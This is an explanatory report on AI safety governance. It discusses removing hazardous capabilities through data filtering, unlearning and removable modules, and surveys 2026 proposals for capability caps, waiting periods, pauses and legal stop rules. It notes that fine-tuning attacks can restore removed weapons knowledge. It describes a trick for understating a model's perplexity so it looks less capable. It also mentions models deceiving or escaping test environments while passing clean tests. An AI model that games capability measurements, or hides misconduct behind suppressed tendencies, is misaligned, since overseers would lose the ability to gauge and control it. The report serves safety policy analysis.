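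These stop rules are stronger than the halt in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ends once the company has specified its safeguards. The automatic pause happens without debate, and a majority can't overrule one reviewer's veto. But all the reviewers with a veto work for OpenAI, and the guidelines, as reported, don't set a level of risk or capability at which they must use it. Three reviewers who see the same incomplete evidence may also make the same mistake.

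OpenAI's concession about rigour also brings back the problem the ceiling was meant to solve. If safety cases become harder to make as models become more capable, reviewers will eventually face a model for which no convincing case exists. A company that judges one case at a time may discover this only after it has partly trained the model and started running it on its own computers.

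## Reducing the hazard itself in a general-purpose model

A developer who can't make a convincing safety case can stop, add another safeguard, or try to make the model less dangerous. Similarly, a plant team with a SIL 4 result must consider making the accident less severe. In the misuse example, a model that gave attackers a thousandth of the help would close the gap left by the safeguards, provided the developer could show that the ability was gone.

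### Inherently safer design

In June 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant near Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. In a 1978 paper called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz drew the lesson that engineers should avoid hazards where they can, instead of building plants full of dangerous material and then controlling it. This approach became known as inherently safer design. The table gives its main methods, with loose counterparts for an AI model.

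| Method | In a plant | For a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Choose a process that never produces the toxic chemical | Keep dangerous knowledge out of training, or cut it out before release |
| Use less | Store kilograms instead of tonnes | Run fewer copies for shorter periods |
| Substitute | Replace a flammable solvent with water | Use a narrow model where the job doesn't need a general one |
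| Moderate | Store the chemical cold or diluted | Withhold internet access, passwords or permission to run code |
| Simplify | Remove valves that operators can set wrongly | Offer a few fixed tools instead of full control of a computer |

The best-known example is the disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984. Water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, and the reaction released a toxic cloud that killed thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration system to keep the liquid cold, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. But operators had switched off the refrigeration, the flare was out of service and the scrubber couldn't handle that much gas.

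The plant made methyl isocyanate only as an intermediate for pesticide. Storing it was convenient but not essential, and a plant that used it as fast as it made it would have had little to leak. Chemists also knew how to make the same pesticide without producing methyl isocyanate, but that route still needed phosgene, another very toxic gas.

### Telling a smaller hazard from a guard

One way to tell reducing a hazard from protecting against it is to assume that every protection fails and ask how much harm is still possible. A smaller tank reduces that harm, but a scrubber doesn't, because it is one of the protections assumed to fail. For an AI model, it also helps to ask how much work it would take to restore the hazard, because anyone with the weights can train the model further.

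Refusal training is hard to classify because, as with Astra, it changes the model but leaves the dangerous ability in place. Feakins and colleagues discuss training on human feedback under hazard elimination, but count guardrails as risk reduction. Against misuse, refusal training is a guard inside the model, since the ability remains and a little further training can remove the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods within several hundred training steps or fewer.

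Whether training reduces the hazard itself is less clear when the worry is the model's own conduct. A tendency to deceive people or break out of a test environment is part of the source of harm, so training that removed it would reduce the hazard. But training that only suppressed the tendency would produce the same clean test results, so the developer might not be able to tell which had happened.

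### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a model ignorant of something is to leave it out of the pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on biology related to weapons. They used a language model to list terms typical of papers on the subject, about 6,000 of them according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the work. They then ran a small classifier on documents containing two or more of these terms, to separate those that dealt with the dangerous topics from those that just happened to mention pathogens. Scanning more than 400 million documents added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

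They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and tested them on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless facts that stand in for weapons knowledge. The test is flawed because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, when guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a version that didn't show the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects.

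The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid one of those methods but had no effect on the filtered models.

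Even so, the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and the researchers concede that anyone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the shortage of good training text to be the bigger obstacle, and note that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. That expense might stop an amateur, but a state could easily afford it.

The filtered models did well on the biology questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text, largely prevented this. Nothing the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, likewise warns that models may acquire the missing abilities through external tools such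 as online search.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is fair when a single page contains the answer, but less reassuring when the task is to find fifty papers and combine them correctly, which is the sort of help an attacker would want from a capable agent.

Anthropic got a weaker result from its own experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Measured against the 25% expected from guessing, the reduction was:

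(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

So about two thirds of the model's small advantage over guessing survived. The filtering caused no significant drop on the tests of useful abilities.

The experiment also showed that a filter can do well in testing and fail in use. When the researchers added the classifier that scored best on artificial examples as a second stage, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. Testing a shutdown on unrealistic demands has the same problem.

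Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, has since explained why the company decided not to rely on this method for chemical and biological weapons. Narrow filtering had little effect on what the models could do, and he expected that effective filtering would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. He also expected models to rely more on looking things up. A researcher who had worked on the 6.9-billion-parameter models replied that Anthropic hadn't said how carefully it had built its filters, or whether it had replaced the deleted documents with harmless biology, which had prevented most of the side effects in their own work. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the method failed or Anthropic gave up on it early.

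Later work suggests that finer filters help. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to match the largest token-filtered model on medical text, compared with about one-thirtieth to match a document-filtered one. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with a slight loss in biology and none in more distant subjects.

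The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size, but the training an attacker needed to undo the filtering shrank as a share of the original training. Restoring knowledge of the subject to the largest filtered model still took 13 times as much text as restoring it to a model that had only unlearned the subject.

All these models are far smaller than frontier models, and the developers best placed to test filtering at full scale have published little about it. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight model, and quotes EleutherAI's Stella Biderman complaining that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

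### Unlearning and its reversal

Filtering can't help a developer who has already trained the model, but unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge afterwards. RMU, one of the strongest, trains the model so that dangerous text produces scrambled internal activity, while the model still processes other text as before. A cruder method, which trains the model to predict dangerous text poorly, lowered a current model's score on hazardous biology to 25% but also lowered its score on school mathematics from 86% to zero.

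Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* and also tested whether unlearning lasts. They further trained each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science material removed. RMU had almost halved the hazardous biology score of Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The further training restored most of the lost score, even though it was not designed to.

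Their own method, REX, works on models built as mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. The researchers add new experts to every layer and continue training, letting dangerous text change only the new experts and ordinary text only the original ones. They then delete the new experts and use light RMU training to clean up what is left. The cleanup matters because deletion alone lowered the biology score only from 83.2% to 62.9%.

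| Version of Qwen3.5 | Hazardous biology, before further training | Hazardous biology, after | General knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| REX, experts deleted before the further training | 32.4% | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| REX, experts reattached for the further training, then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, which describes training that the developer does before release, while the extra experts are still there to absorb any dangerous knowledge that comes back. Somebody who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so the third row is probably a better guide to what their training would do. In that row, the score nearly doubles even though the training text is harmless. REX still beats RMU on both counts, but it removes the hazard far less completely than a chemical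 plant does by never making the dangerous chemical.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Developers can also build the separation in from the start. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that confines biology knowledge to designated parameters. In a model trained on Wikipedia, deleting those parameters gave a better trade-off between removing biology knowledge and retaining other knowledge than filtering the articles did.

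*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, places a small module beside the main network for each sensitive field. Virology text always updates the virology module and only sometimes the main network. Switching off the module leaves a model that resembles one trained without virology. The paper tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and a single training run produced five versions of the model that would otherwise have taken five runs. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results stayed close to those of filtering.

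GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are bad. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the training data, filtering left the model as good in the forbidden fields as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% for GRAM. Once the virology module has been trained on labelled text, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text too. This is a practical advantage because any real dataset is likely to contain mislabelled text, but an ordinary model 60% of the way through training still has a good deal of knowledge.

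Whether a removable module makes the hazard smaller depends on who has it. If a developer deletes the module and publishes the rest, people who download the model get a less dangerous one. If the developer keeps the full model and turns modules on for approved customers, the dangerous ability still exists on its servers, and a thief who copied all the weights would get it. Used this way, modules only restrict access, which is also what OpenAI did with Astra. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) also objects to modular designs because withholding some parameters undermines the purpose of releasing a model openly.

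### Narrower models and less access

A developer can also avoid making a model more general than its job requires. A program that only transcribes speech can't break into a server. Narrowing a model helps when the hazard lies outside its job, but a specialised model for designing viruses could be more dangerous than a general chatbot.

Anthropic has tried to narrow a general-purpose model's abilities slightly. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it disclosed that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities during training. ITPro took this to mean that the company had actively toned them down. Opus 4.7 was weaker at cybersecurity than Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had limited, but it was also less capable overall, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from those training efforts. Anthropic also added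 new safeguards to Opus 4.7, so it evidently didn't regard the reduction as enough.

Restricting what a model can reach is easier and works immediately. An agent without an internet connection can't attack outside systems, and one that can only read a database can't delete it. Roland and colleagues cite the security principle of least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the permissions its task requires. This can reduce the hazard itself, for an agent's own misconduct, if the connection is physically absent. If a setting merely disables the connection, an operator can change the setting, or a capable model may find a way around it.

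Limiting a model's autonomy and access removes much of what customers pay for. A model that may not run code, for example, is a poor assistant for programmers. Limiting access also does little to prevent misuse of the model's knowledge, since a person can copy dangerous instructions from a screen and carry them out elsewhere.

### When the dangerous ability is the useful one

Customers of the Bhopal plant wanted pesticide and had no use for the methyl isocyanate it was made from. Some industrial hazards are harder to separate from the product. Petrol is dangerous because it burns easily, which is also why people buy it, so a refinery can't solve the problem by making petrol that doesn't burn. For a general-purpose model, the question is which dangerous abilities can be separated from what users want, as methyl isocyanate could be, and which are part of it, as with petrol.

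Knowledge of weapons biology looks at least partly separable from a model's other knowledge. The experiments with filters and removable experts all cut scores on hazardous facts while preserving most other knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is possible because precise scientific facts come from a small portion of the training documents, which a filter can find. Filtering works much less well against broad tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

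However, most of the losses were in subjects close to the hazardous biology being removed. In the REX experiments, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions on a general knowledge test but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline after the removal. On one of the models tested, the score in those subjects fell to 68%, compared with 86% after RMU alone. The loss would be noticeable to a vaccine researcher but not to a history teacher. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to cleanly separate wanted and unwanted abilities that overlap heavily.

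In cybersecurity, the hazard seems harder to separate from the useful capability, because defenders and attackers both start by finding flaws. REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.2%, almost to chance, while general knowledge fell by less than two points. But the cybersecurity test measures factual knowledge, and a model could lose the names of attack techniques and still read code well enough to find its flaws. REX may also have damaged the model's programming ability, which the study's general tests didn't cover.

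The hazard from automated research is even harder to reduce, because the ability to speed up AI development draws on programming, mathematics, planning and persistence, all of which companies train for deliberately. Removing a particular set of documents from the training data wouldn't produce a model that is a first-rate software engineer but can't help build the next model. A developer could leave out papers on AI. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out descriptions of how AI systems might deceive or sabotage, which could make some kinds of misconduct less likely. Neither measure would stop a strong general model from working out how to make training more efficient, particularly if researchers gave it the relevant papers.

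General reasoning may eventually weaken the case for filtering biology as well. People worked out the dangerous facts from other facts, and a sufficiently capable model might do the same. There is no direct evidence for this so far, and filtering became more effective as models grew. But the measurements stop at a few billion parameters, and these experiments mostly tested what models could recall or predict, not what they could work out over days of effort with tools.

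Even if filtering removes the targeted knowledge cleanly, developers still can't calculate how much it reduces risk, which a risk assessment requires. If a model's score on weapons questions falls to chance, an attacker's probability of success might fall a thousandfold, or hardly at all if the missing facts are in a textbook and the model mainly helps with troubleshooting. A plant team that halves its stock of gas can calculate how far the smaller cloud would travel, but nobody has a comparable calculation for a test score. Until somebody measures how much a filtered model helps people with a realistic task, a developer should claim only a modest risk reduction from filtering and count it as one of several layers of protection.

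### Mirror-image bacteria

Scientists recently considered safeguards for mirror bacteria and recommended not creating them. The proteins of all known life consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and its DNA is built on right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They said such an organism might evade much of the immune system in people, animals and plants, because immune defences recognise molecules by their shape. Viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. If it escaped and found enough food, it might spread with little to stop it.

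The group doubted that containment would be enough. Laboratories have accidents, and a bacterium engineered to depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature might evolve out of that dependence, or somebody might deliberately remove it. Because the organism would multiply, a single escape could cause the harm. The group therefore advised against creating mirror bacteria, even with built-in containment, unless compelling new evidence showed that they would not be so dangerous. It reached this view without needing a failure probability for the containment. Its case rests on inference, because the decisive experiment would require creating the organism.

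Several things made this decision easier than the equivalent one about AI. Nobody had made a mirror bacterium, and the group thought doing so was at least a decade away, so no company had customers or revenue to lose. Most of the expected benefits also didn't require living mirror cells. Chemists can make mirror-image molecules themselves, which may work as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The scientists supported continuing that work. Some of them had been interested in building mirror cells, which made it harder to dismiss the warning as an attack by outsiders.

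The forbidden object, a living cell made of mirror-image molecules, is also fairly easy to define. Researchers can argue about which preliminary steps come too close, but the cell itself is unmistakable. A model's abilities, by contrast, increase gradually, and METR's plausible range for Anthropic's acceleration included values above and below the threshold.

Rivalry also works differently in the two cases. A country that made mirror bacteria would gain no protection against another country's, but a software company that gave up models able to find flaws might be slower to repair its own products while attackers kept using someone else's models.

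## Proposals to set a maximum capability

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria named something that nobody should build. In late 2026, several proposals tried to do something similar for AI by describing a level of capability that developers should not exceed, at least for now. Such a capability cap applies whatever safeguards surround the model. It is the closest AI counterpart to the top row of the SIL table, but the SIL 4 limit restricts the credit a designer can take for a safeguard, while a capability cap restricts the hazard itself, like a limit on the amount of gas in the vessel.

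A regulator could permanently cap the plant's gas at ten tonnes. Or it could cap the gas at ten tonnes until the operator shows that it can handle twenty. A speed limit would instead let the plant add no more than one tonne a month. The plant could still add 120 tonnes in ten years, so a speed limit gives people time to prepare but never rules out any quantity.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes this restraint from the ability to evaluate risk and from progress in safety. A rising cap depends on all three, because somebody has to evaluate the risk to decide where to set it, developers have to respect it, and safety research has to produce the evidence for raising it.

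None of the main proposals is for a permanent cap.

### OpenAI's call for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit it. Downes (2026), a commentary with the same title, quotes the two principles they propose: that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive capability threshold.

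The capability limit set relative to people is unusual because it would apply even to a well-behaved model. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI argues that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. By that reasoning, a clean test record is not enough to justify a more capable model. The limit could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable.

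OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to concern monitorability, meaning whether developers can reliably keep track of what a model is doing. Eight days earlier, its chief scientist, Pachocki, had proposed more specifically that developers commit not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). His example is a successor to the present method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Such a commitment would be a better stop rule than the halt in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because somebody would have to invent the missing safeguard, not just specify it.

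OpenAI's proposal still lacks most of its terms. Faisal notes that it gives no number for the first threshold, no timetable and no means of enforcement, and doesn't mention government. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company has not specified the cutoff or the evidence needed to pass it, which are separate judgements. A score might show when a model needs extra scrutiny, but reviewers would still have to decide whether people could monitor that model well enough. Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is unfair to the principle, but it accurately describes the proposal's present effect, because a company could endorse it today without changing any of its plans.

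### Perplexity as a measure

OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards these thresholds with perplexity, alongside other tests. A language model predicts text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over a long text:

log-perplexity = average of −ln p

A lower score means better prediction. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70. If he is using natural logarithms, as is usual, a model in that range has an average uncertainty per token about equal to that of a coin toss, since a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

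There is a good argument for using perplexity as the measure. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text, so the predictor's quality shows how the whole field is advancing. Perplexity also captures algorithmic improvements, at least those that improve prediction, whereas a limit on computing power would miss them. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes two METR staff members who welcome OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores, one of them for this reason.

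Comparing companies is harder, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise (the sum of −ln p) of 98, but one company's software splits the passage into 140 tokens and the other's into 175:

98 ÷ 140 = 0.70

98 ÷ 175 = 0.56

The second model appears much more capable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit on this score would restrict Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that they weren't proposing a specific rule and that the adjustment is not hard. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would indeed give both models the same score, but the companies would also need a common test passage. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A shared passage would have to stay out of every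 company's training data but be available to every company's testers.

A developer could also make its model look weaker than it is. Suppose a model assigns 2% of its probability at every step to a nonsense token. Its log-perplexity rises by −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, which is the full width of the range that Pachocki highlights. The model still ranks the sensible tokens in the same order, so it loses almost no capability. An inspector with access to the model could catch this particular trick. Davidmanheim, replying to a commenter who raised the general problem, accepts that deliberately sabotaging the score would be trivial but thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives.

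The measure covers only pretraining, which is its largest gap. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. A cap set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI changed its tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) in those years and tested the models on only a small amount of unseen text.

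Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show where to set the cap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, responded to the graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki doesn't claim to know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 either. A regulator who chose 0.70 would therefore be guessing, and could only add a margin in case the guess was wrong.

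### Amodei's principles and the waiting period

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published his own plan a few hours before OpenAI's post. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for slower progress, but not a halt, so that companies would have time to align and safeguard their models and outsiders could confirm that they had. In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the principles and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

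Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already does. The government could follow a defined procedure, meant to prevent arbitrary decisions, to block releases or internal training if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

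Amodei's other two principles limit capability more directly. One is a rising cap, under which capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of any model whose safety and security had not improved to match. The other is a speed limit, under which a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals.

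Once a wait has started, an inspector can check it with only a calendar and a record of what the model has been doing. A direct limit on the pace of progress would need much better statistics. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* cites an estimate of how fast pretraining algorithms are becoming more efficient, one of the best-measured trends in the field. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a factor of about three. But Amodei's rule still requires someone to judge which models have "significantly greater" capabilities, and a company that improved its model in many small steps could argue that no single step qualified.

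The waits would delay superintelligence by less than their sum, because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits would total 84 days at 14 days each, or 360 days at 60 days each. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the policy to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and got delays of only 37 days for the 14-day wait and 126 days for the 60-day wait.

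The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reached similar results itself. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. He generously applies the wait to every small improvement. Because both sets of figures come from the same group's model, their agreement is little evidence that the model is right. Still, Amodei hoped in September that pacing would gain "an extra year or two", and 126 days is about a third of one year.

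### Proposals to stop first

Lifland supports the waiting period but wants much stronger measures. The AI Futures Project would prefer the United States to pause AI capabilities research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume the research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing its lead. The aim is to prevent anyone from building AI that could end human civilisation until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

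*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) gives the group's reasons for not relying on a rising cap in the meantime. Under such a cap, developers continue until a model needs a safety case they can't make. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. With strong commercial pressure to continue, auditors might therefore approve weak cases, and companies would carry on as before with official approval.

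Westover suggests temporary limits that need no safety case:

- Companies could not use any model made in the previous six months for AI research.
- They could not use any model made after January 2026 for that purpose.
- They could spend no more than a fixed amount of computing power on AI research, such as 10% of the level at the end of 2026, or none at all.

These rules limit the inputs to AI research, and inspectors can count processors and check dates more easily than they can measure intelligence. But rules this simple would also stop research that posed little danger.

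The best-known call for an outright prohibition is a statement the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, along with many others.

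That definition covers only the most dangerous systems. A model that could run an AI laboratory by itself but was poor at, say, understanding films would not meet it, yet might build one that did. A workable ban would need a lower trigger with a safety margin, as Raman and colleagues recommend for other thresholds. The statement also doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or how to measure public support. These gaps are understandable because the statement was more a request for a political mandate than a draft law, but legislators would have to fill them.

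The table sets out the terms of the main proposals.

| Proposal | Kind of limit | What someone would measure | Who decides | What would raise or end the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rising cap | Perplexity and other tests | Not stated | Evidence that people can still monitor the model |
| Amodei's thresholds | Rising cap | Capability, compared with safety and security | Government | Matching improvements in safety and security |
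| Amodei's waiting period | Speed limit | Days since training | Government agency | It ends by itself, but the agency can lengthen it |
| AI Futures Project | Halt, then an international deal | Age of models and computing power used in research | Governments | High confidence in how to build such AI safely |
| October 2025 statement | Prohibition | Superiority to all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | Not stated | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

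### Stop rules in existing law

The closest thing to a binding stop rule is in the European Union, whose AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable general-purpose models. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the company must outline the protections each tier would need. This is close to Anthropic's earlier promise to define the next level in advance, which it withdrew from its policy in March 2025.

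Signatories also agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first make the risks acceptable, for example by adding protections, restricting access, or withholding or recalling the model. This commitment applies to every tier, including any for which nobody has yet worked out adequate safeguards.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, and to require them to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. However, signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it. The Code requires signatories to stop when risk becomes unacceptable, but each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the Commission's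 oversight.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets no maximum capability and doesn't forbid any release. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This can make a voluntary promise enforceable. If OpenAI carried on when its framework required it to halt, California's attorney general could in principle sue. But a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company about to reach its own stop rule can rewrite it. The penalty is also small for a company like Anthropic, which raised 81,000 times the maximum amount in its share sale.

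In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have set a legal stop rule by prohibiting the release of a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to remove the prohibition and rely on disclosure, which brought the act close to California's. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

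Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also opposes letting a company escape liability for harm merely because it complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

### Rival developers and rival states

If a law binds every developer in a country, the objection that a cap holds back only those who obey it largely no longer applies there. Companies can't simply agree on a limit among themselves, because competition law restricts such agreements. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support, so leaving government out of OpenAI's proposal is a serious omission.

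Rival states are harder to deal with. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Postponing dangerous capabilities by two to five months would fit within that lead, but a halt of several years would not. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports. Westover thinks the lead is larger than it looks because much Chinese progress builds on American progress and would slow with it.

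Lifland and Amodei differ mainly over how much time safety research needs. Amodei writes as though a modest slowdown, mostly within the United States, could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small will take many years, longer than any lead the United States has, so an international deal is probably necessary. If Lifland is right, Amodei's waiting period is far too short, but if the research goes as quickly as Amodei suggests, a long halt would give up benefits for little extra safety. Neither has much evidence, because nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent system or measured how long it takes.

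Westover describes the AI Futures Project's fallback as sabotaging China to gain more time for safety work. China could respond with sabotage of its own, and a conflict between two nuclear powers might be more dangerous than the AI that the sabotage was meant to delay.

### Verification

Any shared limit also needs someone to check that developers respect it, and the difficulty of checking depends on what the limit covers. Inspectors could estimate a company's research computing from its processors and electricity use. To enforce a waiting period, they would need to see which model had done which work. Evaluators with an employee's access, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, would be useful for this. Checking a limit on perplexity would require access to the model and to suitable test text. The Chinese and American governments are unlikely to give each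 other's inspectors that sort of access, which favours limits on hardware for an international deal.

Another problem with checking finished models is that researchers can keep improving their algorithms while a cap on models is in force, as Zach Stein-Perlman objects in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. If these improvements doubled the effective computing power of a company's existing computers every year, the company could train a model with eight times as much effective computing power when a three-year cap lifted. A thief who stole the methods could use them before then. A cap on research computing would reduce this build-up, which is why Stein-Perlman and the AI Futures Project both prefer one.

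### The cost of lost benefits

A cap that rises on good evidence only delays the benefits of AI, but people can die because of the delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Westover concedes that a pause could last too long, delaying benefits or letting an adversary get ahead.

A cap on new models would leave people free to use the existing ones. Medical researchers, for example, could continue to use today's models for drug discovery, though more capable models might find treatments that today's can't. A limit on using models for AI research would be less restrictive, because it would apply only to that use. A worldwide ban on more capable models would give up the most potential benefits, which its supporters accept because they believe a failure could be irreversible.

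The benefit of a cap also depends on its timing. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Today's models can deceive and attack, so he considers them "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which is a reason to use a slowdown now for safety research. But someone could always argue that researchers would learn even more from the next, more capable model, and a developer who accepted that argument every time would never stop.
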